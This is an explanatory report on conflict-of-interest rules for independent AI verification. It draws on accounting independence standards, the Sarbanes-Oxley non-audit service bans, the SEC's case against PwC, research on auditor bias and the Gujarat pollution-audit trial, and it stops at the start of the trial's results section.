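# Conflict-of-interest rules for independent AI verification: separating verifiers from firms that inventory or advise on the same systems

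## Why checking your own inventory or advice is a conflict

In independent AI verification, an outside party checks an organisation's AI systems, or its controls over them, against stated criteria and reports the result to people who will rely on it, such as regulators, insurers or patients. A firm that sells these checks may also sell other work on the same systems. Conflict-of-interest rules determine when a firm that has done such work may also do the checks.

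Take a hospital group that uses 100 AI systems. Some read scans, some draft discharge letters, one predicts which patients will miss appointments, and a few came bundled with software that the group bought for another reason. The group might pay outsiders for three jobs:

- **Inventory.** Somebody has to find the systems and list them, with an owner, a purpose and a version for each. The finding goes by the name of discovery.
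- **Advisory work.** This is paid help with designing, choosing, fixing or documenting a system or its controls.
- **Verification.** A firm or nonprofit (an assurance provider, or simply "the verifier") checks the systems or controls and reports. The hospital group is then the audited organisation.

Hospitals already buy this kind of work. Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI in June 2026 (Joint Commission, 2026). It covers how a hospital governs and monitors its AI and trains its staff, but does not validate individual AI products. Hackensack Meridian Health, an 18-hospital system in New Jersey, earned the first certificate in late July, according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*. Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation’s 1st Healthcare AI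 Certification* reports that BENZAIT, a consultancy with 14 staff, had worked with the health system since 2021. BENZAIT helped develop Hackensack Meridian's process for judging AI tools before purchase, conducted risk assessments and assembled the evidence for each of the certification's standards.

The adviser and the verifier were separate organisations there. If BENZAIT had also issued the certificate, it would have been judging a process it had helped to write, using evidence it had gathered.

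### Five threats to independence

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) groups the ways judgement can go wrong into five threats. Its code binds accountants, not AI assessors in general, but the categories apply easily to AI assessment.

A self-review threat is the risk that a professional will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or earlier work, their own or a colleague's, that the current job relies on. In one of IESBA's examples, which is close to the AI case, a firm designs, operates or monitors a client's IT controls and then gives assurance on a report about those controls.

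A firm that checks its own work may be reluctant to report a fault, because that means admitting to it. It may also fail to notice the fault. Suppose a firm writes a hospital group's procedure for testing its scan-reading software, and the procedure compares error rates by patients' age and sex but not by make of scanner, because nobody at the firm thought of scanners. A year later the firm verifies the procedure using a checklist that reflects the same people's thinking, so the checklist omits scanners too. This can happen even if everyone involved is honest, which is why appeals to professional integrity do not solve the problem. IESBA lists some of the biases that contribute to it, including confirmation bias (giving more weight to whatever supports an existing belief) and anchoring on an initial piece of information.

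A self-interest threat is the risk that money or some other stake will sway the verifier. The crudest example is a contingent fee, where payment depends on the result. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, their proposal for auditing the companies that build the most advanced AI, that an auditor on a fixed fee may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding. Advisory contracts make this worse. If a hospital group pays a firm $100,000 for verification and $2 million a year for advice (invented figures), the firm has a great deal to lose from a harsh report.

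Relying on a few clients for most of its fees can also give a firm a conflict of interest, however careful its staff are. Brundage and colleagues note that regulators and standard-setters in other fields typically start to worry when one client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. BENZAIT has four clients. A consultancy with so few clients that took up verification would probably exceed that threshold with most of them.

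Self-interest can also lead a verifier to report too many faults if it sells the repairs. A hospital group that receives a long list of faults with a repair quote attached has reason to question the list.

The remaining three threats are advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Advocacy is the risk that a firm has promoted the client's position so far that it can no longer be objective, as when an adviser has already argued to an insurer that the group's AI programme is sound. Familiarity is the risk that a long or close relationship makes the verifier too sympathetic to the client. Intimidation is the risk that pressure, such as a hint that the group will take its business elsewhere, keeps the verifier from acting objectively. One relationship can create several threats at once, and IESBA tells firms to weigh their combined effect. A long-standing adviser who becomes the verifier could plausibly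 face all five threats.

IESBA divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, often called independence in fact, is the state of mind that lets someone reach a conclusion without influences that compromise their judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the verifier's objectivity had suffered. An assessor can have either one without the other. For example, an assessor with a large advisory contract might still report every fault, while one with no ties might go easy on a hospital because it is famous.

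Verifiers must appear independent as well as be independent, because patients and insurers cannot inspect an assessor's state of mind. They can inspect contracts, owners and fees, so rules have to focus mostly on those. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, treats independence as crucial to public trust in evaluation results. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls acting as both auditor and consultant a serious conflict of interest that may erode trust in AI as well as in audits.

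### What the list leaves out

Most people quickly see why a firm should not verify its own advice. The conflict is less obvious when a firm tests systems it has inventoried, because listing systems does not require judging their quality.

The trouble is that the list fixes what anyone can test. Suppose the hospital group's inventory holds 90 of its 100 systems. The verifier draws ten at random from the list and tests them. The chance of meeting one of the missing ten is zero. With a sample of 45 the chance is zero, and if the verifier tests all 90 it is still zero. Compare a verifier who could somehow draw from the full 100. The chance that a sample of *n* systems includes at least one of the ten is

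1 − C(90, *n*) / C(100, *n*),

where C(*a*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* things from *a*. That comes to about 67% for a sample of ten and about 90% for a sample of 20.

Financial auditors face the same problem. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the US regulator of public-company audits (PCAOB), says that every item in the population should have a chance of being selected, and that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones. The auditor has to sample from another source in which the omitted items would appear. For example, the auditor can sample later cash payments to find purchases that a company left off its books, and shipping documents to find unrecorded sales.

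An incomplete list makes the verdict less certain. Suppose the verifier tests all 90 listed systems and finds faults in nine. The fault rate for the list is exactly 10%, but the rate for the hospital group could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the ten missing systems is faulty, to 19%, if all of them are. The width of that range equals the share of systems missing from the list, so more testing of the listed systems can't narrow it. The true rate seems more likely to be towards the top of the range, since an unlisted system is probably unmonitored too.

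Errors in the entries also do harm. If the inventory lists a tool as a scheduling aid when it actually ranks emergency patients, the verifier may apply the wrong criteria or decide the tool is too minor to test.

A verifier therefore needs a completeness test, meaning its own check that the inventory has not left systems out. PCAOB's *AS 1105* gives auditors a similar duty: when they use information that the company produced, they must test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them. In the hospital group the verifier might look at supplier payments and network traffic, and ask ward staff what they actually use. (Comparing two independently made lists even gives an estimate of how many systems both have missed.)

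Suppose the firm that made the inventory runs that test. It compiled the list from purchasing records, but the ten missing systems arrived as free features in software the group already had, so they do not appear in any purchase order. The firm checks the list against the same records, finds that everything matches, and reports that the inventory is complete. This is a self-review threat even though the test requires no judgment about quality. Self-interest adds to the threat, because each missing system the firm reports is a defect in something it sold.

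The audited organisation can also hide systems, deliberately or otherwise. For the highest levels of assurance at AI developers, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to detect systems that nobody showed them. They suggest tracking the use of computing power, sampling logs at random and protecting whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they say the auditor should draw an adverse inference.

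### Where the tie sits

A verifier can be tied to a client through a person, a team, the firm or its whole corporate group, and a rule that covers only one of these may miss the others.

In June 2026 CMS (2026), the US agency that runs Medicare, issued a final rule on the private bodies that accredit hospitals for the programme. The rule stops an accreditor's owners, surveyors and other employees from taking part in surveying a facility in which they or their immediate family have an interest. It also restricts paid consulting. ACHC's *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), written for that accreditor's own customers, explains that "fee-based consulting" includes services from an accreditor's consulting division or from a separate business entity. Without those words, an accreditor could comply by moving its consultants into a sister company.

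One such sister company is Joint Commission's nonprofit consulting affiliate, now called Joint Commission Resources, which has existed since 1986. *Hospital Accreditation* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined the two organisations. Both accepted that the consulting must not affect the independence of accreditation or appear to. Representative Pete Stark, one of the members who had requested the inquiry, was unsatisfied. He said the accreditor's substantial control over the affiliate gave "numerous opportunities for conflicts of interest", in comments reported in Credentialing Resource Center's *Stark*. GAO reached no conclusion on whether a conflict existed.

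IESBA's definition of self-review covers work by anyone in the firm, yet one of its suggested safeguards is to give the advisory work to people outside the assurance team. It defines that team broadly, including anyone who supervises the lead assessor or recommends that person's pay. If one manager decides both teams' bonuses, the teams are hardly separate in this sense.

### Flag, wall off or exclude

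The weakest response to a tie is to flag and disclose it. A conflict flag records that a proposed verifier, or one of its people or affiliates, has a relevant tie to the client or the system. Brundage and colleagues favour public registers of such ties, and IESBA encourages firms to disclose any self-review threat, and what they did about it, to a regulator that will receive their report. Disclosure does not remove the tie, and it leaves readers to work out whether the tie affected the verification. A patient who learns that the verifier also compiled the hospital group's inventory has reason for doubt but cannot find the ten systems missing from it.

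A firewall goes further by stopping people, information or incentives from passing between advisory and verification work. Under Joint Commission's *Firewall Policy Summary*, accreditation staff and consultants may not share information about any particular healthcare organisation, and consultants may not help a client during a survey or in responding to its findings. The board approves the policy, and an annual audit checks compliance. Joint Commission has defended this arrangement for years, and in its comments to Medicare it traced its operating guidelines back to 1987 (Joint Commission, 2019).

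The published summary mostly covers information and assistance. Financial interests are harder to separate, because the parent organisation can benefit from the success of both arms even if they share no files. A firewall also does little to stop both arms from missing the same things. If a hospital group's verifier is a separate team in the firm that made the inventory, and that team uses the same discovery software, it will miss the same ten systems even if it never sees its colleagues' notes.

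The strongest response is exclusion, which bars a firm or person with a given tie from doing the verification. IESBA requires something similar as a last resort. If safeguards cannot reduce the threat to an acceptable level, the firm must change the advisory service to remove the cause, stop providing the service, or end the assurance work. Medicare's version is narrower. Accreditors may not run mock surveys for providers they accredit before an initial survey or within 12 months of re-accreditation, according to the agency's announcement, carried in HealthcareNOW Radio's *CMS Ensures Accrediting Organizations Uphold Trust in Standards and Oversight*. This works as a cooling-off period, a required gap between the two kinds of work. The rule applies to Medicare accreditation, and Joint Commission's AI certification is a separate, voluntary programme.

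Barring the firm that compiled an inventory from verifying it removes the motive to overlook missing systems, but doesn't ensure that anyone finds them. An unrelated verifier who samples from the same list of 90 systems will also miss any that were left off, unless it tests the list's completeness against other sources.

### The case for one firm

There is a serious argument for letting one firm do both the inventory and the verification. A firm that has spent three months finding the hospital group's systems knows where the records are, which vendors are evasive and which wards ignore the official tools. A new firm has to learn all that at the group's expense, and may never learn some of it. NTIA accepts a similar point about organisations that assess themselves. In 2024, it wrote that they have better access to the relevant material and that internal evaluation was more mature than independent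 evaluation. It added that people who evaluate their own organisation may be more forgiving.

Advice can also make verification more useful. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) want assessors to work throughout a system's life and give concrete recommendations, since problems are usually cheaper to fix early. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a tool that allocates housing assistance at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. They report early evidence that it is usable and finds real problems. But they chose third-party assessment to limit conflicts of interest, and that aim is in tension with giving recommendations. An assessor who tells the hospital group that nobody monitors its triage tool, and then specifies the monitoring scheme, has gone from reporting a finding to giving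 advice and will be checking that scheme at the next visit. Their definition of "third party" is also broad enough to include a colleague in the same organization, as long as that person is outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system.

It is less clear how much of this benefit depends on combining the jobs. The certification process at BENZAIT's client took three weeks and built on a framework that had been in use for four years. An adviser organized the evidence and a separate body read it, so much of the saving from familiarity seems to have remained even with the jobs separated. However, this arrangement lets the adviser influence what the verifier sees first. Financial audit has the longest record on whether advisory work makes audits more lenient in practice.

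The shortage of qualified verifiers is a harder objection to answer. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but third-party firms make up a relatively small part of it. Assurance firms, especially smaller ones, also struggle to attract and keep people with the right skills. IESBA likewise warns accountants that there may be few outside experts in emerging fields. Under a strict exclusion rule, a hospital group that hires the two best local firms for inventory and advice might have no competent verifier left. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues accept some flexibility because of this scarcity, provided that the auditor justifies and prominently discloses each departure from best practice. For example, someone who recently left an AI company might join an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical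 task, while a lead auditor with no direct stake in the company remains responsible for the conclusions.

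## Financial audit: the ban on auditing one's own work

Accountants have argued for decades about whether a firm should sell other services to a company it audits. Until 2002, the large US accounting firms commonly sold consulting, tax advice and computer systems to companies whose accounts they audited. Federal law now bars the auditor of a public company from selling that company certain other services, several of which closely resemble making an AI inventory or advising on AI controls.

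### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using off-the-books partnerships to hide debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron for the 2000 audit and $27 million for other services that year. Outsiders could see the split because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had just started requiring most public companies to disclose information about the non-audit services they bought from their auditors.

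The $27 million Enron paid Andersen for non-audit work drew most of the attention, although its ratio to the audit fee was not unusual. Enron paid $1.08 for other work for every dollar of audit fees. The *Wall Street Journal* examined the first disclosures of 307 large companies in April 2001 and found that they paid their auditors $2.69. Enron's $25 million audit fee was more unusual. *Enron Audit Fee Raises Some Brows* (Los Angeles Times, 2002) compared it with averages of $9 million among companies in the Dow Jones index and $3 million at nine large energy companies. Andersen would have had a great deal to lose by upsetting Enron even if it had sold the company only the audit. A ban on consulting would not remove that problem, which comes from letting a company choose and pay its auditor.

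Congress concluded that an auditor's other services mattered too. In July 2002 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Enron's board had failed to ensure its auditor's independence by letting Andersen do internal audit and consulting work while serving as outside auditor. In its report on the reform bill, the Senate Banking Committee reasoned that a limited set of services creates a fundamental conflict of interest for an auditor and that the law should clearly define them. The president signed the resulting Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002.

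The SEC had already restricted several services in a 2000 rule, but its new limits on internal audit and valuation work were not due to apply until 5 August 2002. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law six days before that date.

### What an auditor may not sell

Section 201 of the act, now part of the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful for a firm to audit a public company and, at the same time, provide it with any of these:

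- bookkeeping
- design and implementation of financial information systems
- appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial work
- outsourced internal audit
- management functions or human resources
- broker, investment adviser or investment banking services
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit
- any other service that PCAOB, the audit regulator, prohibits by regulation.

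A separate provision of the U.S. Code bars a firm that breaks the ban from issuing the audit report. The PCAOB can grant exemptions case by case. Services not on the banned list, including tax advice, remain legal if the company's audit committee approves them in advance.

The SEC's Rule 2-01, set out in *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, provides the definitions. The SEC first considers whether a service creates a mutual or conflicting interest between auditor and client, has the auditor audit its own work, makes it act as the client's management or employee, or makes it the client's advocate. These concerns overlap with the threats in the accountants' ethics code. The general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not be objective and impartial.

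Several of the banned services have close counterparts in AI work. For example, the verifier for the hospital group with 100 AI systems also wants to sell it other help.

An auditor may not design or implement software that aggregates the data underlying a client's financial statements or generates information significant to them. A verifier would do the equivalent in the hospital group by installing the discovery software that compiles the inventory or building the dashboard that tracks error rates in the scan-reading tools.

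*Outsourced internal audit.* Many companies have staff who test the company's controls for management, and some hire a firm to do it. A company's outside auditor may not do this work for controls over the accounts. A verifier that also ran the hospital group's yearly internal AI reviews would similarly be relying on, or judging, its own tests.

The auditor may not perform management functions for the client, such as making its decisions, supervising its staff or doing ongoing monitoring. Advice can easily become a management function. If an adviser lays out three ways of ranking AI tools by risk and the hospital group picks one, management has made the decision. But the adviser has made it if it does the ranking itself and the group signs off without reading it.

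The bookkeeping ban may be the closest match for a plain inventory, since it covers preparing the client's accounting records and "originating source data" for its financial statements. Recording a payment doesn't require judging whether it was wise, but the SEC still bars the auditor from keeping these records because the auditor will later test them.

The bans on bookkeeping, systems design, valuation, actuarial work and internal audit have an exception for cases where it is reasonable to conclude that the results will not be subject to audit procedures. An auditor might therefore be allowed to help with a system unrelated to the accounts. An AI inventory from which the verifier will draw its sample could never qualify. The ban on management functions has no such exception.

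The SEC treats an accounting firm as including all its departments, divisions, parents, subsidiaries and associated entities, in the US and abroad. A firm therefore can't provide a banned service to an audit client by putting its consultants behind a firewall or in a sister company. This is much stricter than the arrangement that lets a hospital accreditor keep a consulting affiliate. However, the ban covers only the period of the accounts under audit and the period of the audit engagement. A firm that finished designing a system before both periods and then won the audit would face only the general test.

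Rule 2-01 also bars auditors from taking contingent fees from audit clients. At all but the smallest firms, it bars audit partners from being paid for selling those clients other services. The partner pay rule seems especially useful for AI verification, where a firm could separate its verifiers from its advisers and still reward the lead assessor for bringing in advisory contracts.

For permitted services, the safeguard is approval by the audit committee, the independent directors who oversee the auditor, so it depends on the committee knowing what it is approving. The committee may approve each job beforehand or set a detailed policy in advance. Services that nobody recognised as non-audit work at the outset may be approved later, before the audit ends, if they total no more than 5% of what the client pays the auditor that year. Companies must disclose the approvals to investors.

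### The software that PwC helped to design

In 2014 PwC was auditing a Nasdaq-listed technology company, which the SEC (2019) called Issuer A in its order against PwC. The company wanted to install governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software, which monitors controls over financial reporting, including which employees can access sensitive financial functions. The company planned to use the software's output when deciding whether those controls worked, and PwC would later have to audit the same controls.

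In April the company's head of internal audit asked Brandon Sprankle, who became a PwC partner that July, whether PwC could implement the software without an independence problem. Sprankle answered that it was "absolutely permitted", though he knew that PwC's own policies did not allow it. He was selling the system while serving as a technology specialist on the team auditing the company, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Brandon Sprankle, CPA* (2019).

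PwC's independence reviewers had to clear such work. Sprankle sent them a draft contract that described the job as assessments, observations and recommendations. The client objected because it thought it was outsourcing an implementation project. After meeting Sprankle, the head of internal audit understood that PwC would do most of the design and implementation, but the final contract still described the work as assessments and high-level recommendations.

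From August to mid-October, PwC staff managed the project, did much of the design and configured the software on a test server. For the configuration, a client employee typed while a PwC employee told him what to do. The client formally approved the work, but its own senior manager said the company had let PwC make the decisions.

The only written description that PwC gave the audit committee was the project's title.

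For a second project, PwC proposed to review an upgrade of the client's main business software, with the client's internal auditors contributing 1,000 hours. This time the audit committee approved the job, at up to $290,000, as non-audit consulting. PwC's reviewers objected that using the client's internal auditors looked like a banned internal audit arrangement, and told the team to drop them or ask the national independence office for clearance. Sprankle instead relabelled the project as part of the audit, and the reviewers approved it without asking why the description had changed. Nobody told the audit committee. The upgraded system would not go live for another two years, so it could not have been part of the 2014 audit.

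In late October 2014, PwC halted the upgrade review because the PCAOB had raised independence concerns about the governance, risk and compliance (GRC) project. PwC still issued an audit report on 13 November stating that it was independent. The SEC found that PwC had failed to properly inform audit committees on 19 engagements for 15 clients between 2013 and 2016. For another client, PwC began work on security controls four months before it was appointed auditor, then billed the work as part of the audit.

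PwC settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2019), the firm gave up $3,830,213 in fees, paid $613,842 in interest and a $3.5 million penalty, and accepted a censure. Sprankle paid $25,000 and lost the right to practise before the SEC, but could reapply after four years. The client's filings broke securities law because its auditor was not independent. According to Cooley PubCo (2019), a law firm's blog, a violation like this can force an auditor to withdraw its report and the client to pay for a new audit.

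The SEC penalized PwC for the conflict itself and for concealing it, and did not find that the GRC project had caused an error in the 2014 accounts. A rule about independence in appearance has to work this way, because waiting for a misstatement would mean acting only after investors had relied on the report. Without a finding of error, the case also doesn't show whether PwC would have been lenient when auditing its own software.

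### How a large firm flags conflicts

An accounting firm with hundreds of thousands of staff cannot rely on them to remember who its audit clients are. Under Rule 2-01, a firm that audits more than 500 SEC-registered companies needs a system that gives its professionals timely information about restricted entities. It also needs written policies, training, yearly inspections and a way to discipline people who break the rules.

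EY's *Independence practices* (2026) describes one such set of tools. The central one, the Global Independence System, is a searchable list of audit clients and their affiliates, with notes on the restrictions that apply to each. It also holds corporate family trees, which the teams serving each client validate. The Service Offering Reference Tool is the master list of services EY may sell, with guidance on which it may provide to audit clients. EY uses a third tool to collect and evaluate proposed business relationships with audit clients before anyone agrees to them.

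Suppose a consultant in Madrid wants to sell an AI inventory to a chain of clinics she doesn't recognize. The chain's corporate family tree shows that its parent is a US-listed company her firm audits, which raises a conflict flag. She looks up the service, finds that it needs clearance, and sends a description to the independence reviewers. If they agree, the parent's audit committee must also approve it.

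The corporate family tree matters because the ban covers affiliates, and the person selling a service often deals with a subsidiary whose name doesn't reveal its parent. EY has its staff keep the data current, and each year it checks a sample of people's personal investments against their account statements. AI verifiers will need similar records to search for a hospital group's parent and subsidiaries, and probably for the suppliers of its main AI systems.

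These tools match a client's name against a list, but they are much weaker at checking whether the description of the service is true. At PwC, the reviewers knew that Issuer A was an audit client. They read a contract that mentioned only recommendations, which the rules may allow, and cleared a project that was really design and implementation. The person who wrote the evidence had a reason to want the project cleared. The relabelled upgrade was worse, because calling it audit work took it out of the review for non-audit services altogether.

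Checking the description against other evidence would have exposed both projects. The client had written that the GRC job was an implementation project, PwC's kick-off slides listed implementation as the goal, and the upgrade's timetable meant it could not have been part of that year's audit. The SEC required PwC to improve its reviews of work in progress, where such evidence turns up. PwC's problems with its controls continued, and GRC Report's *PCAOB Fines PwC $2.75 Million for Quality Control Violations Relating to Independence* describes how the PCAOB later fined the firm again.

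An AI firm could also easily disguise its services with a vague label. A "readiness assessment" might be only a list of gaps, or the firm might have written a hospital group's policies, chosen its monitoring thresholds and filled in its AI inventory. If a conflict register records only the label, readers can't tell which service the firm provided.

### Do other services make audits worse?

The evidence is mixed on whether selling other services makes auditors more lenient. Much of the best-known work draws on a short period, because companies started disclosing fees in February 2001 and Congress banned the most contested services the next year.

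Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, collected auditors' fees from 3,074 shareholder statements filed in the first half of 2001. They could not observe leniency directly, so they looked for signs that managers had manipulated profits and the auditor had allowed it. These signs included narrowly beating analysts' forecasts and reporting large discretionary accruals. Accruals are entries, such as an estimate of unpaid bills, that change profit without any cash moving. The discretionary part is what a statistical model cannot explain from the company's size and sales.

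Companies that paid their auditor a larger share of fees for non-audit work showed more of both signs, while companies with higher audit fees showed less. Share prices also reacted slightly worse on the disclosure date when non-audit fees were high.

These are correlations across companies. A firm that is buying up competitors may have unusual accruals and also need a lot of consulting, however strict its auditor is. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) reran the analysis, adjusting accruals for each company's profitability. The link between the fee share and profit-raising accruals disappeared, and they found no reliable link between the fee share and narrowly beaten forecasts.

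The non-audit share of fees is a poor measure of temptation, because a $1 million consulting job alongside a $1 million audit gives the same share as $20 million alongside $20 million. Chung and Kallapur (2003) instead measured how much each client mattered to the auditor's revenue, for 1,871 clients of the five largest firms, and found no significant link with unusual accruals. Larcker and Richardson (2004) reproduced the original correlation, but when they sorted companies into groups that behaved alike, it held for only about 8.5% of the sample. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) ran a more direct test on more than 1,100 financially distressed companies and found that auditors with larger non-audit fees were no less willing to warn that a client might not survive.

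*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* by Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) is the study closest to the AI question because it separates services by type. It compares companies that restated their accounts between 1995 and 2000 with similar companies that did not. The fee data came from the accounting firms because companies did not publish fees in those years.

The study found no significant link between restatements and fees for financial systems design or internal audit, but some link with fees for other, unspecified services. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax work restated less. One explanation is that tax work teaches an auditor things that help with the audit. People make the same argument for letting one firm both find and verify AI systems.

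The best available test found no harm from the two banned services most like AI inventory and controls work. Advocates of a strict ban should take this result seriously, though it doesn't prove the services are safe. Companies restate their accounts only after somebody finds an error, and an auditor may miss flaws in a system it designed, so its errors may never lead to a restatement. The result also depends on how many companies bought these services from their auditor and how closely the matched companies resembled each other. Since the ban, US researchers have had no lawful sales of these services to public audit clients to study.

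Laboratory experiments give stronger evidence of bias, though they don't specifically support a ban on consulting. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company in each case had hired them, and half imagined being hired by another company that did business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to judge that the accounts followed the rules. In another experiment, students estimated the value of a fictional company for sale. Those playing the seller's auditor valued it about 30% higher than those playing the buyer's auditor, even in private estimates that were rewarded for accuracy.

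In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and colleagues (2006) used findings like these to build a theory they call moral seduction. An auditor makes a small concession to a client, then judges the next one against it, and so drifts without deciding to mislead anyone. Because the auditor sincerely feels objective, threats of punishment for deliberate dishonesty have little effect.

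Role-play differs greatly from a real audit, where a firm can be sued and colleagues review each other's files. Ronald King (2002) found in a laboratory game that students playing auditors trusted managers' empty reassurances too readily, but that this bias disappeared in groups with strong shared norms. In the 2002 role-play experiments, the bias appeared when people only imagined that a client had hired them, even though no one had sold any advice. If the finding carries over to practice, separating advice from verification removes one source of bias but leaves the more basic one, which is being hired by the client.

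### The 2026 review of the rules

The SEC last eased Rule 2-01 in 2020, saying it wanted to focus on the relationships and services most likely to threaten objectivity. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) agreed that a few of the old rules were outdated, but objected that the SEC had ignored extensive evidence of firms failing to comply with existing rules.

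Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant and a retired EY partner, is now leading another review of the independence rules. He told a conference in May 2026 that the PCAOB did not need its own independence rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). The PCAOB took over many of them from the accounting profession's association when it began work in 2003, and Hohl says some now conflict with the SEC's. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026), he plans to refresh staff guidance, then align the PCAOB's rules with the SEC's, and then possibly rewrite the SEC's rules, with a proposal in 2027 at the earliest.

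One of his two main reasons is that independence rules can limit a company's choice of auditor. Ho (2026), in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, reports that he described a company whose audit committee said the restrictions had left it with no choice at all. Only a handful of firms can audit a large multinational. If one runs the company's internal audit, a second is installing its finance software and a third manages its payroll, the company has to hire the fourth, whatever its quality or price. AI verification has the same problem, with far fewer firms to choose from.

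The other reason is AI. Auditors may not have direct business relationships with their audit clients. In an interview summarised by NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society, Hohl described a harder case, in which an audit firm partners with a company it does not audit, and that company uses one of the firm's audit clients to deliver the service. For instance, a firm might resell an AI tool whose maker runs it on the cloud of one of the firm's audit clients. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2026) also reports his suggestion that the rules may need to evolve for such ties.

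Hohl denies that he wants to weaken the rules. *Auditor independence*, an article in the accounting newsletter The Dig by a former consultant who also worked on independence compliance at PwC, disputes this. It argues that large audit firms are automating their audits with software from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft while signing alliances to sell those companies' products to advisory clients. Regulators, it says, should not loosen the rules to accommodate those deals. It also objects that retired EY partners hold the top jobs at the SEC's accounting office, the PCAOB and the accounting standards board. EY once had to stop accepting new SEC-registered audit clients for six months because of its alliance with PeopleSoft, a software company that it audited.

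It also warns that scrapping the PCAOB's rules could let auditors charge clients contingent fees for aggressive tax schemes. This is probably overstated, because the SEC's own rule would still ban contingent fees, except for some tax fees that depend on the outcome of a court case or a government agency's findings.

The PCAOB's Rule 3525 would be a less obvious loss. It requires auditors to describe any non-audit work on financial controls to the audit committee in writing and to discuss how the work might affect their independence. PwC broke this rule on all 19 engagements. The SEC's rule requires advance approval but does not explicitly require the written description or the discussion. Hohl mostly criticizes the older inherited standards, so Rule 3525 may well survive. If it doesn't, the SEC would need to add these requirements to its own rule, or audit committees might see only a project's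 title.

Supervision of audit firms is also changing. In June, PCAOB proposed to drop a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved amendments to the quality-control standard on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The SEC has also cut PCAOB's budget, including for its enforcement unit, but it is setting up its own group to pursue auditors over independence and other matters (Mondaq, *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*). Its chief enforcement accountant says the group will look for fundamental failures and will not second-guess auditors' judgements. Under that approach, a firm that openly sells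 a banned service should be easy to catch, but detecting a misdescribed service, like PwC's, requires someone willing to read the project files.

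## The Gujarat experiment: auditors assigned and paid centrally

In the role-play experiments with accountants, people favoured a client merely because they imagined the client had hired them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a field trial in which clients stopped choosing and paying their auditors. They ran it with the state pollution control board in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, in 2009 and 2010.

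### How factories bought their audits

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court then ordered polluting plants to submit outside audits in addition to the state pollution board's inspections, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the trial. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

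The court added safeguards. Every audit team had to hold relevant degrees and could take on at most 15 plants a year. A firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

None of this stopped plants from shopping for a cheap, lenient auditor. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and plants that stayed in the old system reported paying 24,000 on average. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements and made up the numbers. The board distrusted the reports so much that it barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished because the board was not acting on them.

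### What changed in the trial

The board had no definitive list of the plants that needed an audit. The researchers picked 633 likely ones around Gujarat's two largest cities, assigned half of them at random to a new system, and then removed those that turned out not to qualify. That left 473 plants, with 233 in the new system and 240 in the old one as a control group. The new system differed in four ways:

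- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These "back-checkers" were not allowed to audit plants of this kind themselves, so they were not competing for the same work.
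- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants in both groups.

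### More honest reports and less pollution

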